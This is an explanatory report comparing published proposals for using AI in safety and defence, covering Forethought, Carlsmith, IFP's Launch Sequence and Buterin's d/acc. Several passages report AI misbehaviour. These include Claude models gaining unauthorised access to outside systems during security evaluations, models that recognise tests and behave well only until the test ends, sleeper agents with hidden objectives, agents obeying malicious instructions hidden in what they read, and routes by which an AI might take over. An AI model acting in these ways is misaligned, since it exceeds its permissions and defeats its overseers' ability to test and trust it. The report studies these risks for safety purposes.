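# Proposed uses of AI to speed up safety and defence: what the published lists contain and how they compare

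## Lists of safety and defence uses of AI, and how to compare them

Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and governments have published lists of proposals for using artificial intelligence (AI) to improve safety or defence. Some entries are uses of AI, and others are protective technologies that AI could help to build. They range from products that a small firm could sell, such as a tool that repairs insecure software, to whole research fields, such as keeping AI systems under control.

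People write such lists because AI speeds up many kinds of work, including dangerous kinds, and protective work won't necessarily be among the first to benefit. The research organisation Forethought, in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), accepts that markets will eventually supply most valuable applications, but argues that gaining a few months, or even weeks, can still matter when AI is advancing quickly, because it may determine whether a protective capability arrives before or after the danger it is meant to address. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a narrower worry about AI research itself. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), he expects safety to fall behind if AI systems do more and more of the work of making AI more capable while safety research is still limited by human labour.

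METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published a study in November 2026 suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at the developer Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same month, METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

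The lists therefore concern systems that exist or nearly do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that public models now complete, about half of the time, tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This task length, called the "50% time horizon", was about one hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It is a rough measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed it from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

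### The six bodies of work

The oldest of these proposals is differential technology development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002, and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues elaborated it in 2022. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a political direction in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and *d/acc* (2025), whose title stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Forethought's list of March 2025 collects tools that might help bring about existential security, a state in which the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, is low and stays low. Carlsmith's 2025 essay covers what AI labour could do about one danger, people losing control of AI systems. AI companies also have plans to automate safety research,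 the best known of which is OpenAI's goal, announced in 2023, of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Governments have backed the use of AI in cyber and infrastructure defence, for instance through the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US military research agency DARPA opened in 2023.

The lists come from different kinds of documents, which limits what we can learn from comparing them. An essayist can recommend a tool that nobody is funding, but a government agency funds what falls within its remit. If a cyber defence programme leaves out AI negotiators, for example, that is only weak evidence that its officials think negotiators are worthless.

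### Terms

A general system is an AI model that can do many unrelated kinds of task. The usual examples are the leading language models, which answer questions, write code and analyse documents. A specialised system is one that its developers built or trained for a single kind of task, and it is of little use for others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "general-purpose" and "narrow" AI, but it classes some biological models as general-purpose. It includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because scientists can adapt it to several problems. By the definition above, AlphaFold 3 is specialised, because those problems all lie within one science. The distinction is also less clear in practice, because a language model can now operate a specialised design tool for someone who could not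 use it alone.

Autonomy is how long and how freely a system acts without a person deciding the next step. People easily confuse it with generality, including in several of the arguments in this field. A general model that drafts a letter for someone to read has very little autonomy, whereas a specialised filter that blocks suspicious network traffic all night has a good deal. When Buterin, in *d/acc*, prefers AI "tools" to highly autonomous agents, he is objecting to autonomy, and a general model could meet that objection. The time horizon also differs from autonomy, because it indicates how hard a task a model can finish rather than how long anyone leaves the model alone.

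A task is checkable if its result can be reliably judged by a test, a proof, a measurement or a competent person. Checkability lets people catch an AI system's mistakes. It also helps developers train the system, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) works best where a computer can score each attempt. METR's results of November 2026 fit this pattern. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, models kept improving on tasks that a computer can mark but did less well where the work calls for judgement. METR had asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

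A piece of work can be only partly checkable. For example, code can pass every test and still be code that no one would want to maintain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR notes that AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps) perform substantially worse when evaluators score their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Like most people in the field, Carlsmith uses the term for work on a model's motivations and for oversight and monitoring of its behaviour, but not for efforts to make the wider world harder to attack. That exclusion is why the lists are described as covering both safety and defence uses. Alignment research changes the risky technology itself. A vaccine or a repaired program instead fits Bengio and colleagues' definition of a defensive technology,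 which is one that reduces the risks of another technology without modifying it. Most of the lists contain both kinds of work.

Two further terms come from security studies. The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack in a given domain with those needed to defend. If defenders gain, attacks take more resources or do less damage. A technology is dual-use if it is useful both for protection and for causing harm. Bengio and colleagues give an example from chemistry, in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic.

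### Questions to put to each list

The lists differ a good deal in how much each entry covers. "Automating research into AI safety" and "monitoring for pandemic pathogens" can each occupy one row of a table, yet the first covers most of a scientific field. Counting entries is therefore a poor way to tell what an author emphasises.

A better way to compare the lists is to check whether each author ranks the applications and, if so, which one they put first. Carlsmith names one application as the most important. Forethought sorts its examples into three clusters but does not rank the examples within them, so their order on the page should not be read as a ranking.

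The remaining question is what kind of AI each entry calls for. An author may think a task needs a general system, may choose one only because it is available, or may prefer a specialised system. Authors often don't say which, and one way to find out is to ask whether the proposal would still work without general models. If a protective task needs a general system, it has to wait for the same advances that many of these authors say create the danger. If a specialised system is enough, defenders can build it separately, and perhaps earlier, without adding much to the capabilities that worry them.

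### Two tasks compared

Suppose someone reports a flaw in a software library, which is code that many other programs reuse. A certain input makes the library write to memory it should not touch, and an attacker could use this to take over a computer. An AI system reads the report, writes an input that triggers the flaw, and changes the code. It then runs the same input again, along with the library's existing tests. If the input no longer causes a crash and the tests pass, a maintainer who knows the code reads the change, which may be only a few lines long, and accepts or rejects it.

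Nearly all of this can be checked, though not perfectly. A bad patch can block the one reported input and leave the underlying error in place, or it can break some behaviour that no test covers. The task still meets all of Forethought's criteria for work worth automating: it is worth doing at scale, self-contained with clear inputs and outputs, and feasible. Bengio and colleagues report that in the 2025 final of DARPA's competition, one AI system working autonomously found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some they had not. Finding flaws is a different task from repairing them, but a system that starts from a known flaw only has to repair it.

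An inventory would file this task under cybersecurity. A list ranked by what AI can do today would place it high, even if preventing rarer, larger disasters matters more. A general language model is convenient because it can read both English bug reports and code, but the competitors in DARPA's final also gave their AI systems conventional security tools, and ordinary software runs the tests. A model trained only to repair code might work as well. The task is also dual-use until the flaw is repaired, because an input that triggers the flaw is the first step in an attack.

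Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to give it access to the company's code and computers. The developer must judge whether the model's motives are safe to rely on, meaning whether it would still behave as intended if it had the chance to do otherwise and expected no one to notice. This task would fall under alignment research or risk evaluation in an inventory, and an author who ranks uses by what is at stake would probably place it above any number of patches. But no test settles the question, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

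Developers instead rely on arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument on eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, an examination of how the company trained the models in question, and an assessment of the finished models. Anthropic says that each line alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. This works to the extent that they are independent. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that models notice tests more often than the company believes. If they do, the record of earlier models and the assessment of the new ones could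 both mislead in the same direction.

Outside experts can examine an argument of this sort, but without a known right answer to check it against. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed Anthropic's argument for METR, using only the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

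Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the limits of what can be checked in such work. It covers four occasions on which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. Logs can show whether a model reached the internet, but the relevant ones can be hard to find. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of them. The company then widened the search to some 481 million, scanned them for signs such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The models' motives are harder to establish. The evaluation had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Carrying on was worse if the model doubted what it had been told than if it believed it was doing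 an exercise, yet the commands in the log could look the same in either case.

This second task depends much more on general systems. Specialised classifiers can flag a suspicious transcript, but the task also requires inventing test situations that would reveal misalignment, interpreting millions of pages of behaviour and weighing conflicting evidence. People cannot do all of this at that volume, and METR found current models weak at designing useful tests. Unlike patching, the task can also become partly circular. Anthropic's risk report includes a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment, and when the reviewer comes from the same family as the models under review, how far to trust the review depends partly on whether those models are aligned, which the review is supposed to help establish.

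## The view that protective technologies should arrive before dangerous ones

Many of these lists rest on differential technology development, the idea that if people can't keep a dangerous technology away for good, they can at least try to have the protection ready first. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. Bostrom doubted that anyone could block a feasible technology with large commercial potential, so he proposed influencing the relative speed at which technologies develop. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons.

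Bostrom later generalized this doubt about bans as the "technology completion conjecture". It holds that unless research and development effectively stop, someone will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible. History gives this some support. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviewed past attempts to restrict technologies and found none that was completely effective. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked fairly well because the weapons need rare materials and large facilities. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed because anyone can copy code. If bans mostly delay technologies, the order in which technologies arrive is one of the few things people can still influence.

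*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. Work on responsible innovation had mostly aimed to shape one technology at a time, while this paper is about how technologies affect each other. Its model case is climate policy, where governments advanced low-emission technologies to reduce the harm from fossil fuels.

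*Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, the authors' own summary of their paper, distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, gives the examples of carbon capture at power plants and permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies leave the source of the danger as it is. Sandberg's example is seat belts and airbags, though these arguably modify the car, so the border between safety and defensive technologies isn't sharp. Substitute technologies provide similar benefits at less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

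Later versions of *Differential technology development* are more modest about the idea. The 2022 abstract proposed a "responsible innovation principle", while a December 2023 revision offered "one lens" among others for generating policy options. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), dropped the old name.

### How the order of arrival changes the risk

Suppose a harmful capability, such as a cheap way to make a new pathogen, arrives in year 5 and its countermeasure in year 7. Suppose also that, once the capability exists, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 10% without the countermeasure and 1% with it. The risk over the two unprotected years is then 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the countermeasure arrives in year 4 instead, the risk over the same two years is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. From year 7 onwards, the yearly risk is the same in both cases. The cumulative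 risk by year 20 is about 29% with the late countermeasure and 14% with the early one.

All of the gain comes from closing the gap between years 5 and 7. A countermeasure in year 3 would be no better than one in year 4, at least against this danger. Delaying the harmful capability to year 7 would also close the gap, but bringing both technologies forward by a year would still leave a two-year gap.

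A protective technology should count as having arrived only when it is in use, because it protects no one until it is installed. Permissive action links began to reduce the risk of misuse in the 1960s, but Sandberg notes that the military resented them, was slow to fit them and may even have set the codes to all zeros. In the example, a countermeasure that exists in year 4 but reaches most people in year 8 would count as late.

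*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that protective capabilities may grow relative to dangerous ones even if nobody picks technologies to favour. In its model, large organisations use the newest capabilities for protection, and the small organisations that pose the danger get the same capabilities *T* years later. If capabilities grow at a rate *g* per year, the large organisations are ahead by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*T*. With a ten-year lag, that factor is 1.34 at 3% annual growth and 1.79 at 6%. Faster science therefore raises the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities. AI could weaken this effect by giving small organisations some of the new capabilities immediately. If they get half of what they would otherwise have to wait for, the two factors fall to 1.15 and 1.28.

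The result assumes that the well-resourced actors are the defenders. It also concerns a ratio of totals, which can be good even if the one missing countermeasure is the vaccine for the pathogen that someone releases. The model is therefore a reason not to slow science in general, but particular pairs of threat and protection still need to be examined.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether protective or dangerous technologies would arrive first if AI systems carried out AI research themselves. If forecasting attacks is easier to automate than helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, automation could favour defenders. But safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

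### From a principle to a list of projects

To turn the idea into a list, a funder has to estimate how serious each danger is and when it will arrive, find technologies that would reduce it, and work out whether somebody will build them in time anyway. In the example above, moving the countermeasure from year 7 to year 6 cuts the risk over the two years from 19% to about 11%, so a project with a 50% chance of achieving this reduces the expected risk by about four percentage points. But if a company is going to sell the countermeasure in year 6 anyway, the project does not reduce the risk, no matter how dangerous the pathogen is.

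It is easiest to tell which technologies interact when the link between them is direct. Sandberg's clearest case is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which will be able to break nearly all current encryption once they are fully developed. This encryption directly counters a specific threat, and developers can start work on it before the threat exists. Sandberg also favours technologies that improve on something that already works and whose results people can judge without a dispute about values. He adds that being unglamorous is often a good sign, presumably because dull work is more likely to lack funding.

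He expects the approach to do worse with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. This matters for lists about AI because a funder can predict fairly well what a better screening tool for DNA orders would do, but not what a more capable general model would do.

Recent list-makers have mostly kept only the part of Bostrom's proposal about speeding up protective technologies. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that slowing a technology puts the funder in conflict with people who want it and fails if any one developer continues, whereas a single willing funder is enough to speed one up. Forethought still wants some effort to go into slowing risky AI developments, but considers this less promising and less neglected. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also expects the coordination needed for a delay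 to be difficult, but argues that delaying advanced AI by an extra year might reduce total risk even if other dangerous technologies went ahead. A later section examines whether extra money changes when technologies arrive.

### The Launch Sequence

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American non-profit that works on science and technology policy, has tried to build such a list. *The Launch Sequence* (2025) collects 16 project proposals, most of which IFP published in August 2025. In the foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, IFP says it draws on differential technology development, "progress studies" and defensive acceleration, whose best-known version is Buterin's d/acc.

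IFP also criticises the original idea for considering only the risks of new technologies and neglecting what people lose when useful ones come late. The foreword cites an estimate by Jacob Trefethen, who makes grants in global health, that a set of achievable medical technologies would save about 3.6 million lives a year. Nine of the 16 projects accordingly concern science. Four would supply AI developers with data. One would open up inaccessible data, another would fund laboratories to record how research is done, a third would build a database of a million peptides (short protein-like molecules) for antibiotic research, and the fourth would recover what the US drug regulator knows about failed drugs. Two more projects would change how public bodies fund large AI projects and how they steer AI towards national priorities. The other three are automated replication of published studies, "self-driving"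 laboratories that make and test new materials, and a map of the wiring of the mammalian brain, which IFP hopes will also help make AI more robust.

The seven security projects are closer to what Bostrom had in mind.

| Project | Aim | What AI does in it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics | Gather the data needed to spot new outbreaks by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample | Detects pathogens in the data |
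| Operation Patchlight | Give defenders an advantage in cybersecurity | Works for the defenders |
| The Great Refactor | Remove memory-safety flaws from critical open-source code | Hardens the code at scale |
| The Infinity Project | Use mathematical proof to improve science and security | Helps with the mathematics |
| A Sprint Toward Security Level 5 | Protect American AI from attacks by nation states | Is the thing to protect |
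| Preventing AI Sleeper Agents | Have the US defence department test models for hidden unreliability | Is the thing to test |
| Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification | Build checks into AI hardware to create trust and limit misuse | Is the thing to check |

In three of the seven, then, AI is the source of the problem and need not be part of the solution. IFP allows this deliberately. The rules for its second round, opened in January 2026, require advanced AI to be a key part of either the problem or the solution. A plan to manufacture better protective equipment would qualify, because AI may make engineered viruses easier to produce. Anyone counting the uses of AI on this list has to leave such projects out.

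IFP invited experts to write the first 16 plans. For the second round, it accepts pitches of 200 to 400 words from anyone, asks the promising applicants for an outline, and then helps each author write a full plan over about 8 to 14 weeks, with comments from outside experts. A pitch must explain why the problem is important and why the market won't solve it fast enough, which is the test of neglect described earlier. The advisers include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Kathleen Fisher, who heads the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

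The second round covers science, security and the adaptation of institutions. Its security proposals include training tasks that would make AI better at proving software correct, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, and a clearing house where AI companies and DNA suppliers could pool weak warning signs of bioterrorism. IFP has also added a heading for alignment and control, which includes AI agents that search other models for hidden objectives. For institutions, it suggests AI mediators for disputes and tools that attach crowd-written context to any web page.

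The projects in both rounds are unranked. IFP's test determines which projects get onto the list, but not whether pathogen detection should come before code repair if there is money for only one. The foreword partly fills this gap with advice on timing. IFP expects AI to advance soonest where models can easily process a field's knowledge, people can verify solutions quickly, and new capabilities are quick to deploy. In cybersecurity, it thinks that speeding up defence may be sufficient. It considers parts of biology to favour the attacker, because vaccines and air disinfection would spread more slowly than the worst pandemics. It recommended waiting to prove all critical software secure, because doing so would have been enormously expensive in 2025 but better models could suddenly make it affordable. In the meantime, the sensible thing to fund was a way of measuring when that had happened.

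IFP reported in January 2026 that the proposal for new funding mechanisms had inspired a billion-dollar programme at the US National Science Foundation, and that donors had set up a fund to buy drug companies' regulatory documents. Among the security projects, it said, The Great Refactor's author had won grants to explore founding a non-profit. It added that several other authors were continuing related work at their own institutions. The largest sum therefore went to general science funding, which may be a good use of money but does little to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones.

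### Foresight and technologies that change sides

A funder who wants protection to come first must know in advance which technologies protect. Sandberg collects cases that suggest this is difficult. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. People usually credit the machine gun with helping defenders in the First World War, so a technology can favour defence and still fail to reduce the killing. In the 1960s Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design the stealth bomber.

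Substitutes can also cause new problems. The refrigerants that manufacturers adopted in the 1990s to protect the ozone layer turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and the European Union later banned the worst of them from new cars. Waiting for better evidence has a drawback too. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* explains that by the time a technology's effects are clear, people and institutions depend on it and changing course is expensive.

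Sandberg replies that foresight can be useful even when it is unreliable. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than conventional weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Gradual progress also helps, because small versions of a problem come before large ones. Slow adoption helps too, as it did with cars, where it gave engineers time to make them safer. Sandbrink and colleagues add that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology.

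Sandberg also replies that a good protective project can go ahead if just one funder recognises it, so the mistakes of other funders do less damage. That is true, but a dangerous project can also go ahead if just one funder mistakes it for a protective one. The reply is most convincing for projects like quantum-safe encryption, where a mistake would waste money without arming anyone.

A dual-use system, such as one that finds flaws in software, helps whoever runs it first, so Chan and colleagues ask whether defenders can deploy it before harmful uses spread. Their question concerns the order of uses rather than inventions, and a funder can act on it, for instance by paying for repairs to critical software before a new model's general release. This report later covers the evidence on whether defenders in cybersecurity get that head start. In biology, Sandberg recommends making the protective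 technology itself safe. For example, researchers who alter organisms' genetic code to prevent gene exchange with wild organisms would also make sure that the new code gives the altered organisms no advantage in the wild.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defensive acceleration as a main strategy, because defences would have to be good enough in every domain where an attack could be catastrophic. It accepts that the approach could avert some of the risks. IFP accepts much of this argument in its own proposals for biology. Alongside air disinfection and faster vaccines, it wants companies that make DNA to screen their orders and verify their customers, which would help keep a dangerous capability out of people's hands while the defences catch up.

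## The d/acc agenda and the role it gives AI

Vitalik Buterin's agenda adds a political condition to differential technology development. A technology should make defence easier relative to attack, and people should be able to use it without handing more power to a central authority. He set this out in *My techno-optimism*, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto". Buterin agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology is very harmful, but he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to lead to the right technologies. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels improved so much because worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them for decades.

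### The four domains

Buterin first separates the world of atoms from the world of bits. He splits the physical side by scale, into large-scale defence and biology. He splits the digital side by how easily reasonable people could agree on who the attacker is. They would agree about a thief who breaks into a digital wallet, so stopping the thief is cyber defence. They may well disagree about who is spreading falsehoods in a political argument, and Buterin calls protection in such cases "info-defense".

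| Domain | Technologies Buterin lists |
|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, satellite internet, missile defence, self-sufficient settlements on other planets |
| Biological | Air filters, far-ultraviolet light, air-quality monitors, cheap rapid tests, early warning from public data and wastewater, open-source vaccines, masks |
| Cyber | Secure chips in phones, browsers that isolate programs from the rest of the computer, hardened operating systems, replacements for passwords, blockchains, zero-knowledge proofs |
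| Information | Crowd-written fact checks, prediction markets, digital wallets that warn of scams |

He ranks neither these technologies nor the domains. He comes closest when he calls resilient infrastructure the "most underrated" defence in the large-scale physical domain. He reasons that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than from the blast and radiation, and that equipment for living without those supply chains is of little use to an attacker. Calling infrastructure underrated implies that it is neglected, but a funder couldn't use that to decide whether to choose it over vaccines.

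The agenda's most concrete plan is for biology. Buterin wants a system that detects a new pandemic automatically and gives people around the world a locally made vaccine within a month, ideally as a nose spray they can take themselves. Cleaner indoor air would slow the disease in the meantime. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a 2021 cryptocurrency windfall, already pays for many such projects and requires them to be open source.

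Zero-knowledge proofs are the clearest example of how the defensive and political aims fit together. They let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A passport holder could prove to a website that she is a citizen of some country without revealing who she is. The website could then keep out bots without collecting names or blocking whole countries.

### Why Buterin ties defence to decentralisation

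In *d/acc*, Buterin argues that free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy. Where it is hard, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest. He points to mountains, which helped Switzerland and the stateless peoples of upland Southeast Asia stay independent, and to the open Eurasian steppes, which he calls the opposite of a "governance utopia". These examples illustrate the mechanism but hardly test it, since mountains have sheltered autocrats too.

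*My techno-optimism* gives a smaller example from Buterin's own experience. While advising Gitcoin Grants, which divides money among projects according to how many people donate to them, he proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's share. Many participants hated the idea. He concluded that groups find it much harder to respond fairly to harm than to reward good work, which is why even democratic organisations often leave decisions about harm to a central board. Defensive technology reduces the number of these decisions. If computers are secure, for instance, governments have less need to hunt down each hacker.

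He also worries that the centre can be the source of danger. In *d/acc* he suggests that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid pandemic, and he criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne. He also ran nine small social media polls asking whether people would prefer one group to monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead or everyone to be delayed by ten years. Most respondents chose the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven of them. His followers are not a representative sample of the public, but the result suggests that distrust of a monopoly doesn't depend much on who would hold it.

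Buterin admitted that some of the technologies in the 2023 essay did not fit well under defence. One was pol.is, a tool that helps communities find points on which opposing camps agree. In *d/acc* he therefore added an axis to his chart running from "survive" to "thrive", and argued that the same research often serves both ends. Studying how viruses persist in the body might explain long Covid and also help with ageing. Solar panels and batteries support economic growth and supply power when the grid fails. The axis makes room for his hopes for the future, but it also makes the agenda less selective, because much of medicine and clean energy would qualify by helping people to thrive.

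### What AI does in the agenda

AI hardly appears among the protective technologies listed in 2023. The only explicit use in the four domains is having AI systems trade in prediction markets, which work poorly on most subjects because too few people bet on them. Otherwise AI appears mainly as a danger, because a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) might kill everyone or because AI would let a small elite watch and control everybody else.

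By January 2025 Buterin had matched defences to three ways an AI might take over the world. According to *d/acc*, it could hack computers, which calls for cyber defence; release a "super-plague", which calls for biological defence; or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other, which calls for information defence. *d/acc* lists no takeover route for the large-scale physical domain, although robots and drones would seem to belong there. It also leaves out the 2023 essay's worry that people might survive in comfort but lose any real say in how the world is run, which air filters and secure software would not prevent.

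The 2025 essay also gives AI a larger role. Some of the uses are general, such as making software easier to write and helping to build the other technologies on the list. In a scenario set in 2042, a person with an immune condition has an open-source assistant that runs on her own device and uses air-quality data to recommend safe restaurants. Other people's assistants check the mathematical proofs that the system keeps its users' data private. Her assistant also plans routes and evenings out, so it would have to be a general system, but small enough to run locally.

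The most developed use is "deep funding", a method for dividing money among open-source projects that depend on each other. Jurors answer a small random sample of comparisons, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and by how much. Anyone may enter an AI model that answers all the comparisons. The method then finds the weighted combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers and uses it for the remaining comparisons. Buterin describes it as an "open market of AIs as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". The jurors partly check the models, because models whose answers differ from theirs get less weight. However, this check covers only the sample, and no one checks the jurors' own answers.

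He has since extended the idea beyond funding. According to HodlFM, he said that language models "massively scale human judgement" and that this makes it worth revisiting older schemes for decentralised coordination that were limited by human attention.

### Tools rather than agents

In 2023 Buterin rejected two common plans for superintelligent AI. One would have a single international body build it, but he doubts that people trust anyone with so much power. The other would have many AI systems keep each other in check, but his experience with Ethereum makes him doubt that such a balance would last. The share of the network running its most popular software fell from above 70% to below 45% only because people worked deliberately to reduce it. An AI that improves itself could pull ahead too quickly for people to restore the balance, and even a stable balance among superintelligent systems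 would leave humans as "pets".

Buterin's alternative in *My techno-optimism* is to build AI that extends what people can do and keeps them involved throughout. Most image generators take one instruction and do the rest. He prefers something closer to Photoshop, where the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture. He argues that if people contribute at every step, they have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI, and the AI is less likely to act on aims that no one shares.

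Buterin doesn't think such tools would be enough for long. He expects someone eventually to build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and no group of people working tools by hand could compete with it. He therefore wants brain-computer interfaces next, and later for people to merge with machines, possibly including uploading minds to computers. These later stages of his plan rely on technology that is immature or doesn't exist.

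Competition is a problem even for that first stage. Buterin argues that civilisations in which humans play a secondary role would outperform those that insist on human control, and the same pressure gives companies a reason to prefer agents to tools. His own forecasts now include agents. In a Singapore talk that FintecDaily published in October as *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), he expected people to have AI agents write scripts and carry out blockchain transactions for them, and thought that applications might give way to agents dealing directly with each other. He warned that agents can misread their users' intentions or obey malicious instructions hidden in what they read. A market of bots trading with each other is much further from a tool than an agent that carries out one user's request, which is still fairly close to one.

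### The short-timelines objection

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people working on AI safety. They said the world could build all these defences if it had half a century to prepare. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, they argued, speeding up good technologies won't be enough, and governments must also slow the dangerous ones.

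In *d/acc*, Buterin accepts that this calls for an answer, though he is wary of most regulation. A 2024 California bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Buterin also thinks that militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt them from safety rules.

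He would start with legal liability for harm. He considers users the best people to hold liable, because they decide what an AI does, but would include the firms that develop and deploy it, since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause catastrophic harm. Hospitals, laboratories and data centres would then have a reason to secure their systems, which would spread defensive technology without a regulator having to specify it. Liability still wouldn't apply to a military or anyone else above the law.

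If that proved too weak, Buterin would support a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Makers of industrial AI hardware would add a chip that lets a machine run only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so nobody could keep one country's or company's machines running without letting all the others run too. Consumer devices would be exempt, which is one reason he doesn't aim for 100%.

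The machines need all three signatures, so any one of the bodies could stop them by refusing to sign. That gives three institutions a good deal of power under an agenda that tries to avoid central points of control, even if the rule treats everyone equally. The scheme would also cover only hardware built after manufacturers adopted the chip, so it would help least when very little time remains, which is the case that prompted it. Buterin calls both measures temporary. He expects laptops to match a supercomputer's capabilities about five years later, and the defences would have to be ready by then.

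The objection has become stronger since Buterin answered it. He wrote that his arguments are more compelling the longer the timelines are, and timelines have since become shorter. In July 2025, in *My response to AI 2027*, he noted that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every seven months, which would bring it to the length of a whole human career in the mid-2030s. On METR's figures for November 2026, a career of 80,000 working hours is about eleven and a half doublings away, or three and a half years, which would be 2030, though such a long extrapolation is not very reliable.

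### Whether defence must hold everywhere

More time does not remove the objection in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that defences must hold in every dangerous domain. If defences in three domains each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all three held would be only 73%.

Buterin had already answered a version of this in an interview about d/acc. He said that strong defences in one domain can make up for weak ones in another. His example was cannons, which defeated castles, though warfare as a whole does not clearly favour attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. That may be true of armies, which can retreat or fight elsewhere, but it is harder to see how secure software would make up for a biological virus that no one can contain.

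In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. In one branch of the scenario, which is by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030 and then triggers them, killing almost everyone. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

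He roughly estimates that, for airborne disease, better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, near the top of the 10 to 20 that he claims. He says this would stop even measles, which is usually estimated to spread from one case to 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 brings that down to one or fewer, so outbreaks would fade. Dividing by 10 leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread. His conclusion therefore holds only if the reduction is at the optimistic end of his range and the measures are in use nearly everywhere.

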